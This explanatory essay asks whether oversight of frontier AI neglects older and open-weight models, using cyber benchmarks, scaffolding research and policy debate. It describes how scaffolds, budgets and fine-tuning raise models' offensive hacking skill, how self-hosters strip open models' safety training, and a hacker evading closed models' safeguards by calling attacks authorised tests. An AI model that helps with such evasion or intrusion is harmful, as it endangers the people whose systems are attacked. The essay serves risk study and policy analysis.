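# Does oversight of new frontier AI models neglect older and open-weight ones?

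## How a released model gains abilities without retraining

Oversight of advanced AI models means finding out whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into computer networks, and deciding what safeguards it needs. Much of this work happens around the launch of a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability at the time of its release. Release screening is the testing, reporting or approval that such a launch triggers.

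A model's abilities can grow after launch. People build better software around it or let it run for longer, and if the developer has published its weights, they can also train it further. Launch is a natural time to test because the developer can still hold the model back, but some see a gap in oversight of these later gains, mainly for older models and those anyone can download. Most of the public evidence on this comes from cybersecurity.

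### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. The program then takes in text and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so a copy that has answered a million questions is identical to the one released on launch day. A released model whose weights stay the same is a fixed model. If it does something in December that nobody saw it do in June, either nobody tried properly to get it to do that in June or something outside the model has changed.

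Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service or an authorised host, so the developer can monitor how they use it, add filters and withdraw it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, or weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded the Chinese model's weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai, the model's developer. Anyone with enough hardware can do the same, and Z.ai cannot later change or withdraw their copies. The model's refusals will not stop these users for long either, because, as CAISI notes, people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards.

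### What a scaffold adds

In a chat window, a model can only write a reply. If a user asks for a program that triggers a certain bug, the model has to write all of it without running any of it. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks, and lets it act in many steps. The model and its scaffold together make an agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) counts how an agent explores, plans and splits up a task as scaffolding, along with the tools it can use.

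The core of most scaffolds is a loop. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write it as three steps, which repeat at each moment t:

- Act: rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ). The model reads its memory m and writes a response r, which contains an action a, such as a command to open a file.
- Execute: sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The scaffold runs that command on a computer, which moves from one state s to the next and returns an observation o, such as the file's contents or an error message.
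- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The scaffold adds the response and the observation to the memory.

Only the first step uses the model's weights. The other two are ordinary software, which anyone who runs the agent can rewrite. In the 2024 version, the memory held only the three latest responses and observations. Newer scaffolds have the model summarise its history when the record grows too long, so a run can continue far beyond the amount of text the model can read at once. This greatly expands what an agent can attempt, and it requires no change to the weights.

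The loop explains why the same weights can fail in a chat window and succeed inside an agent. Suppose a model's draft of some program works 5% of the time, which is the success rate a user gets in a chat. An agent that can test each draft and try again will succeed within twenty independent tries about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if it learns nothing from its failures, and it can usually learn something from an error message. The gain depends on being able to tell a good draft from a bad one. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits this method unusually well because it tends to be clear whether the attacker has got in or obtained the secret.

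Adding to a model's scaffold can help or hurt its performance, depending on the model. When Zhang and colleagues tried four scaffolds on the best models of 2024, web search and a fuller command terminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o.

### Scaffolds, budgets and fine-tuning

A post-training enhancement is anything that makes a model more capable after its main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted these enhancements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. For oversight, it matters more whether an enhancement changes the model's weights, and the 2023 categories don't separate enhancements that way. Several of the tool enhancements they reviewed, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, involved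 a little retraining.

A larger token budget, like a better scaffold, can extend what a model can do without changing the model itself. The budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, and it serves as a measure of how long the model may work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts the model's input, output and reasoning against the budget. Raising it takes money and patience but no technical skill. A user can use the tokens on one long run or on many separate ones, though separate runs help only where the target allows a fresh start. For example, an attacker can make a thousand attempts against a program on their own machine, but not against a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses.

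Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller body of data, often to bring out a particular skill. It produces new weights and so, strictly, a new model. Davidson and colleagues found that it usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, at a time when one estimate put the cost of computing for GPT-4's training at about $50 million. The developer of a closed model decides who, if anyone, may fine-tune it, but no one controls who fine-tunes an open-weight model. Evidence that fine-tuning made an open model better at hacking therefore has little bearing on a closed model that its developer has kept unchanged on its own service.

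A model's weights can also change while its name stays the same. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, examined two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer, Anthropic, had given only to selected partners because of its hacking skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Because the weights had changed, this result doesn't show how much a model can gain without retraining.

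### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused skills that cyber tests measure, finding flaws and exploiting them. Finding a flaw means spotting a weakness in software, such as a line of code that could let someone corrupt the computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that uses the weakness to crash the program or, much worse, run the attacker's commands. An attack requires both skills, but finding a flaw is often enough for a defender to repair it.

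Models do not improve at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities at the same rate. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic reports that the model had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained "substantially behind" the company's Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A demonstration that an older model can find a famous bug therefore does not show whether it can exploit that bug.

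The simplest of the common tests are capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. InterCode CTF has 100 problems from a competition for high-school students. Cybench has 40 from professional-level contests, which took the fastest human teams from two minutes to almost 25 hours to solve, depending on the problem.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 past flaws from 188 real software projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the code that contains it, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts only if it crashes the old version of the program and not the repaired one.

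*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) starts about where CyberGym stops. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands. Lee and Brumley criticize earlier tests for counting a crash as success, when a crash is a long way from control. Their May 2026 results support this criticism, since the eight publicly available models they tried routinely caused crashes but almost never took control. Mythos Preview, by contrast, ran arbitrary commands on 18 of the 41 flaws. Because the agent receives the fix along with the flaw, ExploitBench measures very little of a model's skill at finding flaws.

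Real intrusions combine many such steps. Testers can watch a model attempt a whole attack in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The best-known range, AISI's "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders or defensive software, and isn't penalized for actions that would raise an alarm. Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, but because of these conditions, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* draws no conclusion about well-defended systems. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders.

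Epoch AI judged that the strongest models had nearly saturated Cybench and CyberGym by June 2026, so the two tests could no longer rank those models. Both tests can still measure changes in weaker models, which makes them more useful for older and smaller systems than for new ones.

### What a release test measures

A dangerous-capability test needs a set of tasks, a scaffold, a budget and a scoring method. Often it also has a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a law or company policy calls for extra safeguards. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is typical. Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI dated its assessment July 8. For one of the cyber tests, CAISI used the ExploitBench tasks, with a plain loop of the kind described above as the scaffold and a budget of 300 messages per task. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available capabilities, against 40.7% for OpenAI's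 GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The American models ran without their developers' outer layer of safeguards, because refusals would have hidden the ability CAISI wanted to measure. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models instead of a threshold, and judged it level in cyber skills with Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

Under OpenAI's policy, as described in *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general statement of the goal. No single score can establish this, so OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with experts' own trials against a hardened browser and operating system before placing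 Astra at this level, the first of its models to reach it. In its plain-language version of the finding, OpenAI says Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access", so the finding describes a model inside a scaffold.

McFadyen and colleagues call benchmark scores "protocol-dependent" and point out that a failure may only mean that the model ran out of budget. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The model solved five of the six on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt as well. Scores also depend on the scaffold. In Lee and Brumley's trials, GPT-5.5 reached full command execution on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool, but fell one step short in the standard setup. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found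 that two unchanged open-weight models scored higher on ExploitBench when their runs continued past the point where the agent would have stopped.

Elicitation, the testers' term for trying to bring out the most a model can do, competes with the aim of comparing models fairly. AISI deliberately keeps its low cap and simple scaffold so that results from different years stay comparable, and says that this understates what models can do. The low cap is sensible for tracking trends, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to what a determined group with a large budget could get from the same weights. A regulator who uses them as such a guide will be too relaxed.

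Scores also become outdated. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI, worried about contamination (the chance that a model saw test material during its training), then built a new set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Developers change their tests as the old ones get too easy. The five cyber evaluations that Anthropic lists for Opus 5, for example, include neither Cybench nor CyberGym. Even when a test keeps its name, old and new scores may not be comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's earlier scores for the handling of harmful requests are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. An older model's file can thus consist of results on tests no longer used on newer models, under budgets that now look small. Updating the file requires running the model again.

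### What would count as neglect

Testers can allow in advance for some improvement after release. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, a margin below the capability threshold, so that safeguards apply before a model is known to be dangerous. If the margin is wide enough, gains from better scaffolds and longer runs won't push the model past the threshold, and the test at release is sufficient. Whether it is wide enough depends on how large those gains turn out to be, which someone has to check by retesting the model.

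An old model can improve without oversight having failed. Many gains are harmless, and some dangerous ones would be found by a company that retests on a schedule or an official body that monitors the models people use. Neglect here means that a model gains a dangerous ability after release and no rule or routine would lead anyone to look for it. For example, if a two-year-old open-weight model crossed a danger threshold inside a new scaffold, that would be neglect if its developer owed no further test and no agency had reason to run one, even if a hobbyist happened to notice. The question is whether such cases exist now or soon will, and whether more attention to older and open-weight models would catch them.

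## Three views of where oversight should look

Nobody can retest every model in every scaffold at every budget, so the argument about neglect is largely about where to direct limited effort. People with a frontier-first view would concentrate on new frontier models. Those with a whole-system view think testers should judge a model together with its scaffold and keep judging it after release. Those with a defence-first view expect capable models to spread regardless of what anyone screens, so they would put the effort into protecting the computers those models might attack.

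One organisation can hold parts of several of these views. Anthropic kept a frontier model from general release because of its hacking skill, but also predicted that similar skill would soon be widespread. One security company's evidence supports the whole-system view, but the company concludes from it that defence should come first.

### Concentrating on new frontier models

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a detailed regulatory case for looking at the frontier. They argue that the best first filter for choosing which models to examine is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Both links are loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but it is practical to use because a developer can estimate it before training starts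 and a cloud provider can help verify it without learning how the model works. The regulator therefore knows which company to talk to while the model is still on that company's own machines. Tests of the model's abilities then determine what safeguards it needs.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the frontier at between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. They give priority to models above it because these "may have unprecedented and hard-to-predict dangerous capabilities", and because studying them gives governments an early sense of what is coming. A lower threshold adds a margin of safety, but it also brings in many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. Each of them files reports, and a regulator needs staff to verify those reports. They estimate that the computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so a threshold at that level would apply to a few rich companies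 that can afford to comply.

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute figure, because other companies and hobbyists may fine-tune one model many times, and measuring and retesting each version would be a heavy burden for little information. They prefer one thorough examination, in which the testers themselves apply fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out what the model can do. Minor variations on a model examined this way may not need another examination, but Heim and Koessler suggest repeating the tests periodically, and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new family of models.

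They expect the frontier to stay the most important place to look because, they argue, enhancements rarely change which models are strongest. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review measures an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C performs, once enhanced, as well as an unenhanced model trained with a larger amount, C′, the gain is g = C′/C. Heim and Koessler cite gains of 5 to 20. Training compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so a gain of 5 was equivalent to about 1.2 years of growth (log 5 / log 4) and a gain of 20 to about 2.2 years. An older model in a good scaffold could thus match a newer one without a scaffold.

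But people can put the newer model in the same scaffold. If the scaffold has the same effect as multiplying each model's training compute by g, an older model with compute C₁ and a newer one with C₂ move to gC₁ and gC₂, and the ratio between them stays at C₂/C₁. Some enhancements work better on larger models, which widens the gap. This algebra is a simplification, because gains differ across tasks and models. Heim and Koessler conclude that enhancements are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" several generations of growth in compute. They add that compute would become a worse guide if the first, large training run mattered less to a model's final ability.

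The argument is sound about rank, but a capability threshold is a fixed level. If a model becomes dangerous at level T, then gC₁ can pass T even while the newer model stays well ahead. Heim and Koessler accept this, writing that enhancements can raise a model's absolute capabilities but are less likely to change its relative ones. Whether absolute or relative capability matters depends on the victim. The attacker's relative position matters to a software company that checks its code with the newest model, but for a hospital that runs unpatched software, it only matters whether the attacker's model is good enough.

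Heim and Koessler read the European Union's AI Act as aimed at the models at and above the frontier at any given time, so its compute threshold would have to move with the frontier. If the threshold rose, a model could drop out of scrutiny without having changed, or even after gaining abilities from a new scaffold.

The other half of the frontier-first case is that a developer can still act before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders want that skill, but if the model were generally available, it could also "accelerate offensive exploitation". Largely for this reason, Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave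 it to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on safeguards for dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction. The decision therefore depended on one company's judgement, and a competitor with an equally capable model could have decided otherwise.

Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. It planned to develop safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, try them first on a less risky model, and eventually offer models of this class to everyone. Simon Willison, a programmer who quoted the plan on his weblog, thought the security risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Nine weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*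 (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for the general public, with safeguards against infrastructure hacking and questions about sensitive biology. A version with some of those safeguards lifted, Mythos 5, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. In this case, screening at launch delayed the general release, and both Anthropic and its partners had work to do in the meantime. The developer of an open-weight model can also delay release, but it cannot keep its filters in place once it publishes the weights.

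The delay is most useful if people elsewhere use it too. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, an undated page for customers, Anthropic expects these abilities to be widely accessible "within months" and urges software companies, open-source maintainers and governments to build an advantage before then. On this reasoning, a test of one closed model also indicates what many people will soon be able to do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to the danger that AI models will try to take control from people. If companies learned to align their closed models while open models remained dangerous, he argues, the closed models' lead would leave some months for warnings and preparation, though he worries more about misuse by humans.

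A forecast of this kind needs a follow-up. If testers learn that a closed model can do something dangerous, someone has to notice when a freely downloadable model can do it too, but no one has that job under the frontier-first view.

### Judging the whole system after release

Davidson and colleagues treat the result of a dangerous-capability test as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a scaffold with which the model does better. They infer that testers should use the best enhancements available at the time and still expect others to do better.

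Rules that apply only to large training runs will miss much of this later improvement. Such rules rely on very few organisations being able to afford to buy or rent the chips for training a frontier model, so that a government can keep track of them. Davidson and colleagues found enhancements whose training cost was under 0.01% of the original run. For GPT-4, whose computing bill they put at $50 million, that is less than $5,000. A regulator watching for large purchases of computing would not see spending that small, and a scaffold that needs no training would be even harder to detect. They conclude that governance should extend to enhancements and deployment, but leave open how anyone would quickly spot a dangerous enhancement or stop people from applying it.

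Their answer at the moment of release is the safety buffer, which lowers the trigger for safeguards from the danger level T to T − b, where b is the improvement that later enhancements might bring. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the warning threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeded 10% of the time on ten of twenty tasks and never on the rest would meet the threshold, even though it failed 95% of its attempts overall. Such a sensitive threshold may be warranted because an agent that can check its own work and try again may turn an occasional success into a dependable one.

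The frontier-first view also accepts a buffer. Heim and Koessler write that regulators could add a buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" in training compute to allow for better enhancements. A regulator who believed that danger began at 10²⁶ operations would then start overseeing models at 10²⁵.

The right width for the buffer is much harder to determine. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as more enhancements are combined, and they call for research into whether the total gain has a ceiling. Some techniques seem to offer only a one-time gain. For instance, taking the most common of many answers is so simple that there may be little left to improve. Others, such as tools and agent design, had already been improved several times by 2023.

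The right size for the buffer also depends on how the model reaches its users. Davidson and colleagues note that a developer who monitors how people use a model and cuts off risky uses can manage with a smaller buffer. By the same logic, an open-weight model needs the largest buffer, because its developer can do neither and the copies may stay in use for years. But a buffer large enough for every enhancement anyone might invent in that time would block the release of many models that never become dangerous.

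Wei and colleagues, arguing from the attacker's side, write that most audits of frontier models "fail to account for the degrees of freedom available to adversaries". Theft and extortion bring in enough money to pay for a good deal of computing, which an attacker can use to improve the agent as well as run it. They consider an attacker with a limited computing budget and no help from experts or stronger models. During an attack, the attacker can make more attempts, let each one run longer, or have the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure. Before an attack, the attacker can fine-tune the model on its own successes or have it redesign its own scaffold. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, so anyone who can run the model can use the other methods. In their experiment, a small computing budget markedly improved an open-weight model's hacking.

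Wei and colleagues therefore argue that assessments must be dynamic, meaning that testers should measure how far an attacker could push an agent as well as how it performs when tested. At a minimum, they want testers to increase the number and length of attempts until scores stop rising, and to publish evidence that they have stopped. This advice is useful because an outsider can check whether testers followed it. However, scores may level off too early if testers only repeat their attempts, since Wei and colleagues found that rewriting the instructions between attempts worked better. They also want separate assessments for targets that an attacker can repeatedly attack afresh and targets that remember earlier attempts, because the attacker's options differ so much between the two.

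Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, goes further and plays down the model itself. In April 2026, within days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, he wrote in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". A moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. AISLE sells such a system, so Fort has a commercial reason to emphasize its value.

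Fort divides the work into separate jobs: searching a large body of code for places to examine, spotting the flaw in a given piece of code, separating real flaws from false alarms, and writing a repair. Building an exploit is a further job, which defenders need less often. Each job places different demands on a model, and Fort holds that price, speed and the security expertise built into the scaffold matter at least as much as the model's intelligence. With a cheap model, a defender can examine all the code instead of having to choose which parts to check, as with an expensive one. He reports that small open-weight models, when given the relevant code, reproduced much of the analysis that Anthropic had publicised.

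Fort's own caveats narrow the claim. The models received the right piece of code in isolation, sometimes with hints, and had no tools to test their ideas. He also grants that building exploits may depend more on frontier models than finding flaws does. That matters a great deal for oversight, since a flaw leads to an attack only when someone exploits it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, offers support from outside the security business. It describes purpose-built systems in which "even less capable models have outperformed more powerful ones". This need not contradict Heim and Koessler, whose claim concerns models with the same enhancements. But users do not all have the same scaffold, so ranking models by strength is a poor guide to which users are most dangerous.

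If much of the ability comes from the system built around a model, then a developer who tests the model before launch is testing something that other people will finish building. Those people may be security companies, criminals or hobbyists, and a regulator learns little about them from the developer's test. An official tester also can't easily reproduce a private scaffold. Fort advises defenders to start building systems now, but he does not ask for more oversight.

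The main difficulty with the whole-system view is the number of systems. Ten models, twenty scaffolds and three budgets make 600 combinations, and fine-tuning adds more. A workable programme would have to be selective, for example by testing the few most capable open-weight models once or twice a year in the best publicly available scaffold. This is close to the periodic retests that Heim and Koessler suggest, although they would put most of the effort elsewhere.

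### Letting models spread and strengthening defences

The defence-first case is that attackers and defenders can use the same model, and defenders may gain more from it. Security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models…* that the thing to watch is "who adopts the capabilities in what way and how fast". He thinks defenders start with an advantage because they far outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before they release it.

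Saxe also hypothesises that defenders will gain more from the new tools than skilled attackers will. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, as companies discover when they hire testers to try, so AI adds little to what it can do. Defenders are losing at present, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. In support, Saxe notes that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations. His argument doesn't cover novices, who cannot break into whatever they like today and may have the most to gain.

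Saxe argues that restrictions on closed models hurt defenders rather than attackers. Saxe expects that attackers will not rely heavily on a service whose staff watch for abuse and block the people responsible. Instead, they will take an open-weight model, which is only months behind, strip out its safety training and fine-tune it for attack, while defenders face the closed models' refusals. Saxe therefore wants frontier hacking skills to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring and rapid response to abuse. In an earlier post, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe objected to guardrails and to passing security questions to weaker models, because these also hold back the start-ups and independent researchers who build tools for defenders.

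Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he thinks, most AI in democracies will run on Chinese models, which will execute commands on the servers that societies depend on. He concedes that such releases would give attackers more capability "in the shadows", but thinks dependence on China is by far the greater risk, though he puts no figure on either. He also thinks that halting the spread would take more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on other matters.

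He would instead have organisations do mostly unglamorous work, which means closing administrative pages that anyone on the internet can reach, requiring a second proof of identity at login, replacing software with known flaws, removing excess account permissions, dividing their networks internally and repairing their logging. The great strength of this defence-first position is that the measures protect against attackers using any model, old or new, open or closed, and against attackers using none. A hospital that has done this work is safer even if testers never learn which model crossed a threshold in which scaffold.

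Tom Uren, who writes a weekly newsletter on security policy, reaches a similar conclusion from an official warning. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes them to believe that governments can no longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users. He agrees and thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. In his view, they should put less emphasis on compulsory guardrails and export bans and more on tightening security in public and private systems. Uren admits this will be hard work, but calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable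 battle".

Part of his case also applies to closed models. Looking for weaknesses in a company's network involves the same work whether or not the company has paid for it, so a model can't distinguish the two from the request alone. Uren gives the example of a hacker who got past the safeguards of two closed models by describing his attacks as authorised tests. The example supports Uren's doubts about guardrails, but it also counts against Saxe's expectation that attackers will avoid services that monitor them.

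Supporters of open-weight models add that defenders need these models. In *When guardrails go wrong*, an item in his newsletter The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cites an accidental attack on Hugging Face as a clear example of open models making defence easier. He accuses the makers of closed models of lobbying to "hamstring their open weight competitors". Lawfare has relayed a related claim that leading AI companies or their allies ask the Trump administration every few months to ban open-weight models. The claim comes from a source whom Axios described as close to the administration. The companies that warn about open models have money at stake, as does AISLE on the other side of the argument, but these interests don't settle whether the warnings are correct.

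Defence-first reasoning can apply beyond computers when someone who knows how to do harm must still take another step to do it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders as AI makes expert knowledge of biology easier to obtain. Screening checks the order itself, so it applies whichever model the customer consulted. The article also calls for changes in how developers release open models, so it does not treat defence as a substitute for careful release.

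Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, shows how events can strain this position. In the spring, his post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called the delay before open models reproduce a closed model's abilities a "total blessing", good for both safety and the open ecosystem. The same delay makes frontier testing useful as a warning. Early in the autumn he went further and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that this would have been an acceleration rather than a "step change in risk". His evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that he judged had reached the level of Mythos Preview. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed.

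A series of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, and some people called it Black October. On October 30, Lambert (2026) revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stood by it, "but I'm nervous about it", and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, with a period of turbulence along the way. He gave more credit to those in AI safety who had spoken in measured terms of a new era of instability, but still thought others had exaggerated. He also noted that a flaw does harm only in combination with several other things. For example, someone who can attack visitors to a website still has to get people to visit it.

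A month without visible disaster is weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model and victims may discover a break-in long after it happens. A surge in disclosures is also inconclusive. It shows that people are finding flaws, but many of those people are defenders who report flaws so that they get fixed. Lambert took reports that security responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working, but the strain could equally be a sign of how little spare capacity the system has.

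Tests of older and open-weight models still have a use under the defence-first view. An official deciding whether to replace a vulnerable network this year or in three years needs to know what a freely available model can do now. Defenders would use the test results to forecast threats, and no release would depend on them.

### Where the views part

These writers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Heim and Koessler would repeat tests periodically, Davidson and colleagues want thorough testing before deployment, and Saxe wants developers to monitor closed models closely. They disagree about where additional testers and funding should go, and that disagreement depends on six points.

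- The size of the gains from scaffolds and longer runs. A modest safety buffer can cover small gains. If a fixed model improves a lot and keeps improving, no affordable buffer will do, and somebody has to retest. An average could mislead here, because gains may be large on tasks where the agent can check its own work and small elsewhere.

- Whether older models reach the abilities for which developers restricted newer ones. A model can improve greatly from a low starting point and still be harmless. Mythos Preview provides a reference, since Anthropic has explained which abilities led it to limit access. Any comparison has to keep finding flaws apart from exploiting them.

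- The length of the lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. A long lag makes the frontier a useful warning and gives defenders time to act on it. With no lag at all, holding back a closed model would achieve very little. The lag for hacking may also differ from the lag for general ability.

- What attackers do. Wei and colleagues' concern is greatest if attackers invest in better scaffolds for the models they already have. If most simply move to the newest model they can get, older models matter less, whatever they are capable of. Saxe's case depends on attackers avoiding monitored services and on defenders adopting AI faster than attackers do.

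- What current rules cover. The charge of neglect fails if laws or company policies already require someone to look again after release. Much depends on the trigger. Anthropic's policy, for instance, calls for a published discussion when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. An old model in a new scaffold is not a release, so only the regular risk reports could catch it.

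- Whether anyone can do anything after release. With an open-weight model, the remaining options are mostly to warn people, repair the software it might attack and be more careful with the next release. If those steps prevent enough harm, it is worth paying to find out what old models have learned to do in new scaffolds. If they don't, the decision that counts is the one before the weights become public, and testers should spend their time there, on new open-weight models as well as on the frontier.

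## How much a better scaffold adds to an unchanged model

Researchers can measure what a scaffold adds by running the same model on the same tasks with different software around it. Several groups have done this for hacking since 2024, and their results vary widely. In one comparison, a more elaborate scaffold led to about one more solved problem on a 40-problem test. In another, the same model broke into 3 simulated networks with one scaffold and 37 with the other. Most of the variation comes from the choice of baseline and the kind of task.

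### Gains in units of training compute

Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to put such gains on a common scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2×10²⁴ operations, and a new scaffold raises its score on a programming test from 40% to 55%. If the developer's models need 10²⁵ training operations to reach 55% without the scaffold, the gain is 10²⁵ ÷ (2×10²⁴) = 5. On that test, the model with its scaffold performs like one trained with five times as much compute. Under a law based on training compute, such as the EU's AI Act with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, it would still count as a 2×10²⁴ model.

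Each gain applies only to the test on which it was measured. In the 2023 review, training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on instruction-following tests more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but did not improve its scores on many other language tests.

Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on results from other papers, not their own experiments, and could often give only a minimum gain. For instance, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but the comparison couldn't show how much more. Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any single estimate and trust the overall pattern more.

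Only one of their figures is for an agent scaffold. It shows a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, at about 80 times the running cost. They reviewed two other scaffolds but had too little data to calculate a gain for either. None of the tests in their table involved hacking, so the familiar range of 5 to 20 is a reason to expect scaffolds to matter in cybersecurity, but it does not measure how much they help there.

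### From a single answer to a set of tools

Scores can rise a lot when a model that had no scaffold gets one. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, presented Project Naptime, a scaffold that lets a model investigate code with tools such as a debugger. They tried it on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test. The best score on problems involving buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On a harder set, "Advanced Memory Corruption", it rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

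The first result is a twentyfold improvement and the second about threefold, but both depend on a weak baseline. The old scores came from Meta's original paper, where CyberSecEval required an exploit in a single turn, as Wei and colleagues note. Models in those tests had to answer without running anything, while models in the new tests could test their work. The figures are also top scores, so the old and new ones may belong to different models. Glazunov and Brand wrote that the tools still needed "substantial progress" before they could have a meaningful impact.

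Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In autumn 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced the first real-world flaw Big Sleep had found, an exploitable memory error in the widely used database engine SQLite. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report. According to Willison in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, and the fix came before the flaw reached a released version. The find showed that a general-purpose model in a good scaffold could do useful security work, but without a baseline it can't show how much of that work was due to the scaffold.

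### What $36 of computing bought

The Princeton-led experiment by Wei and colleagues starts with a model that already has a scaffold, which is closer to what happens after a release. They imagine an attacker who has Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, and an existing scaffold for hacking competitions. The attacker also has 8 hours of computing time, costing less than $36, on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The attacker can use this time to make more or longer attempts, or to improve the agent in the ways described earlier.

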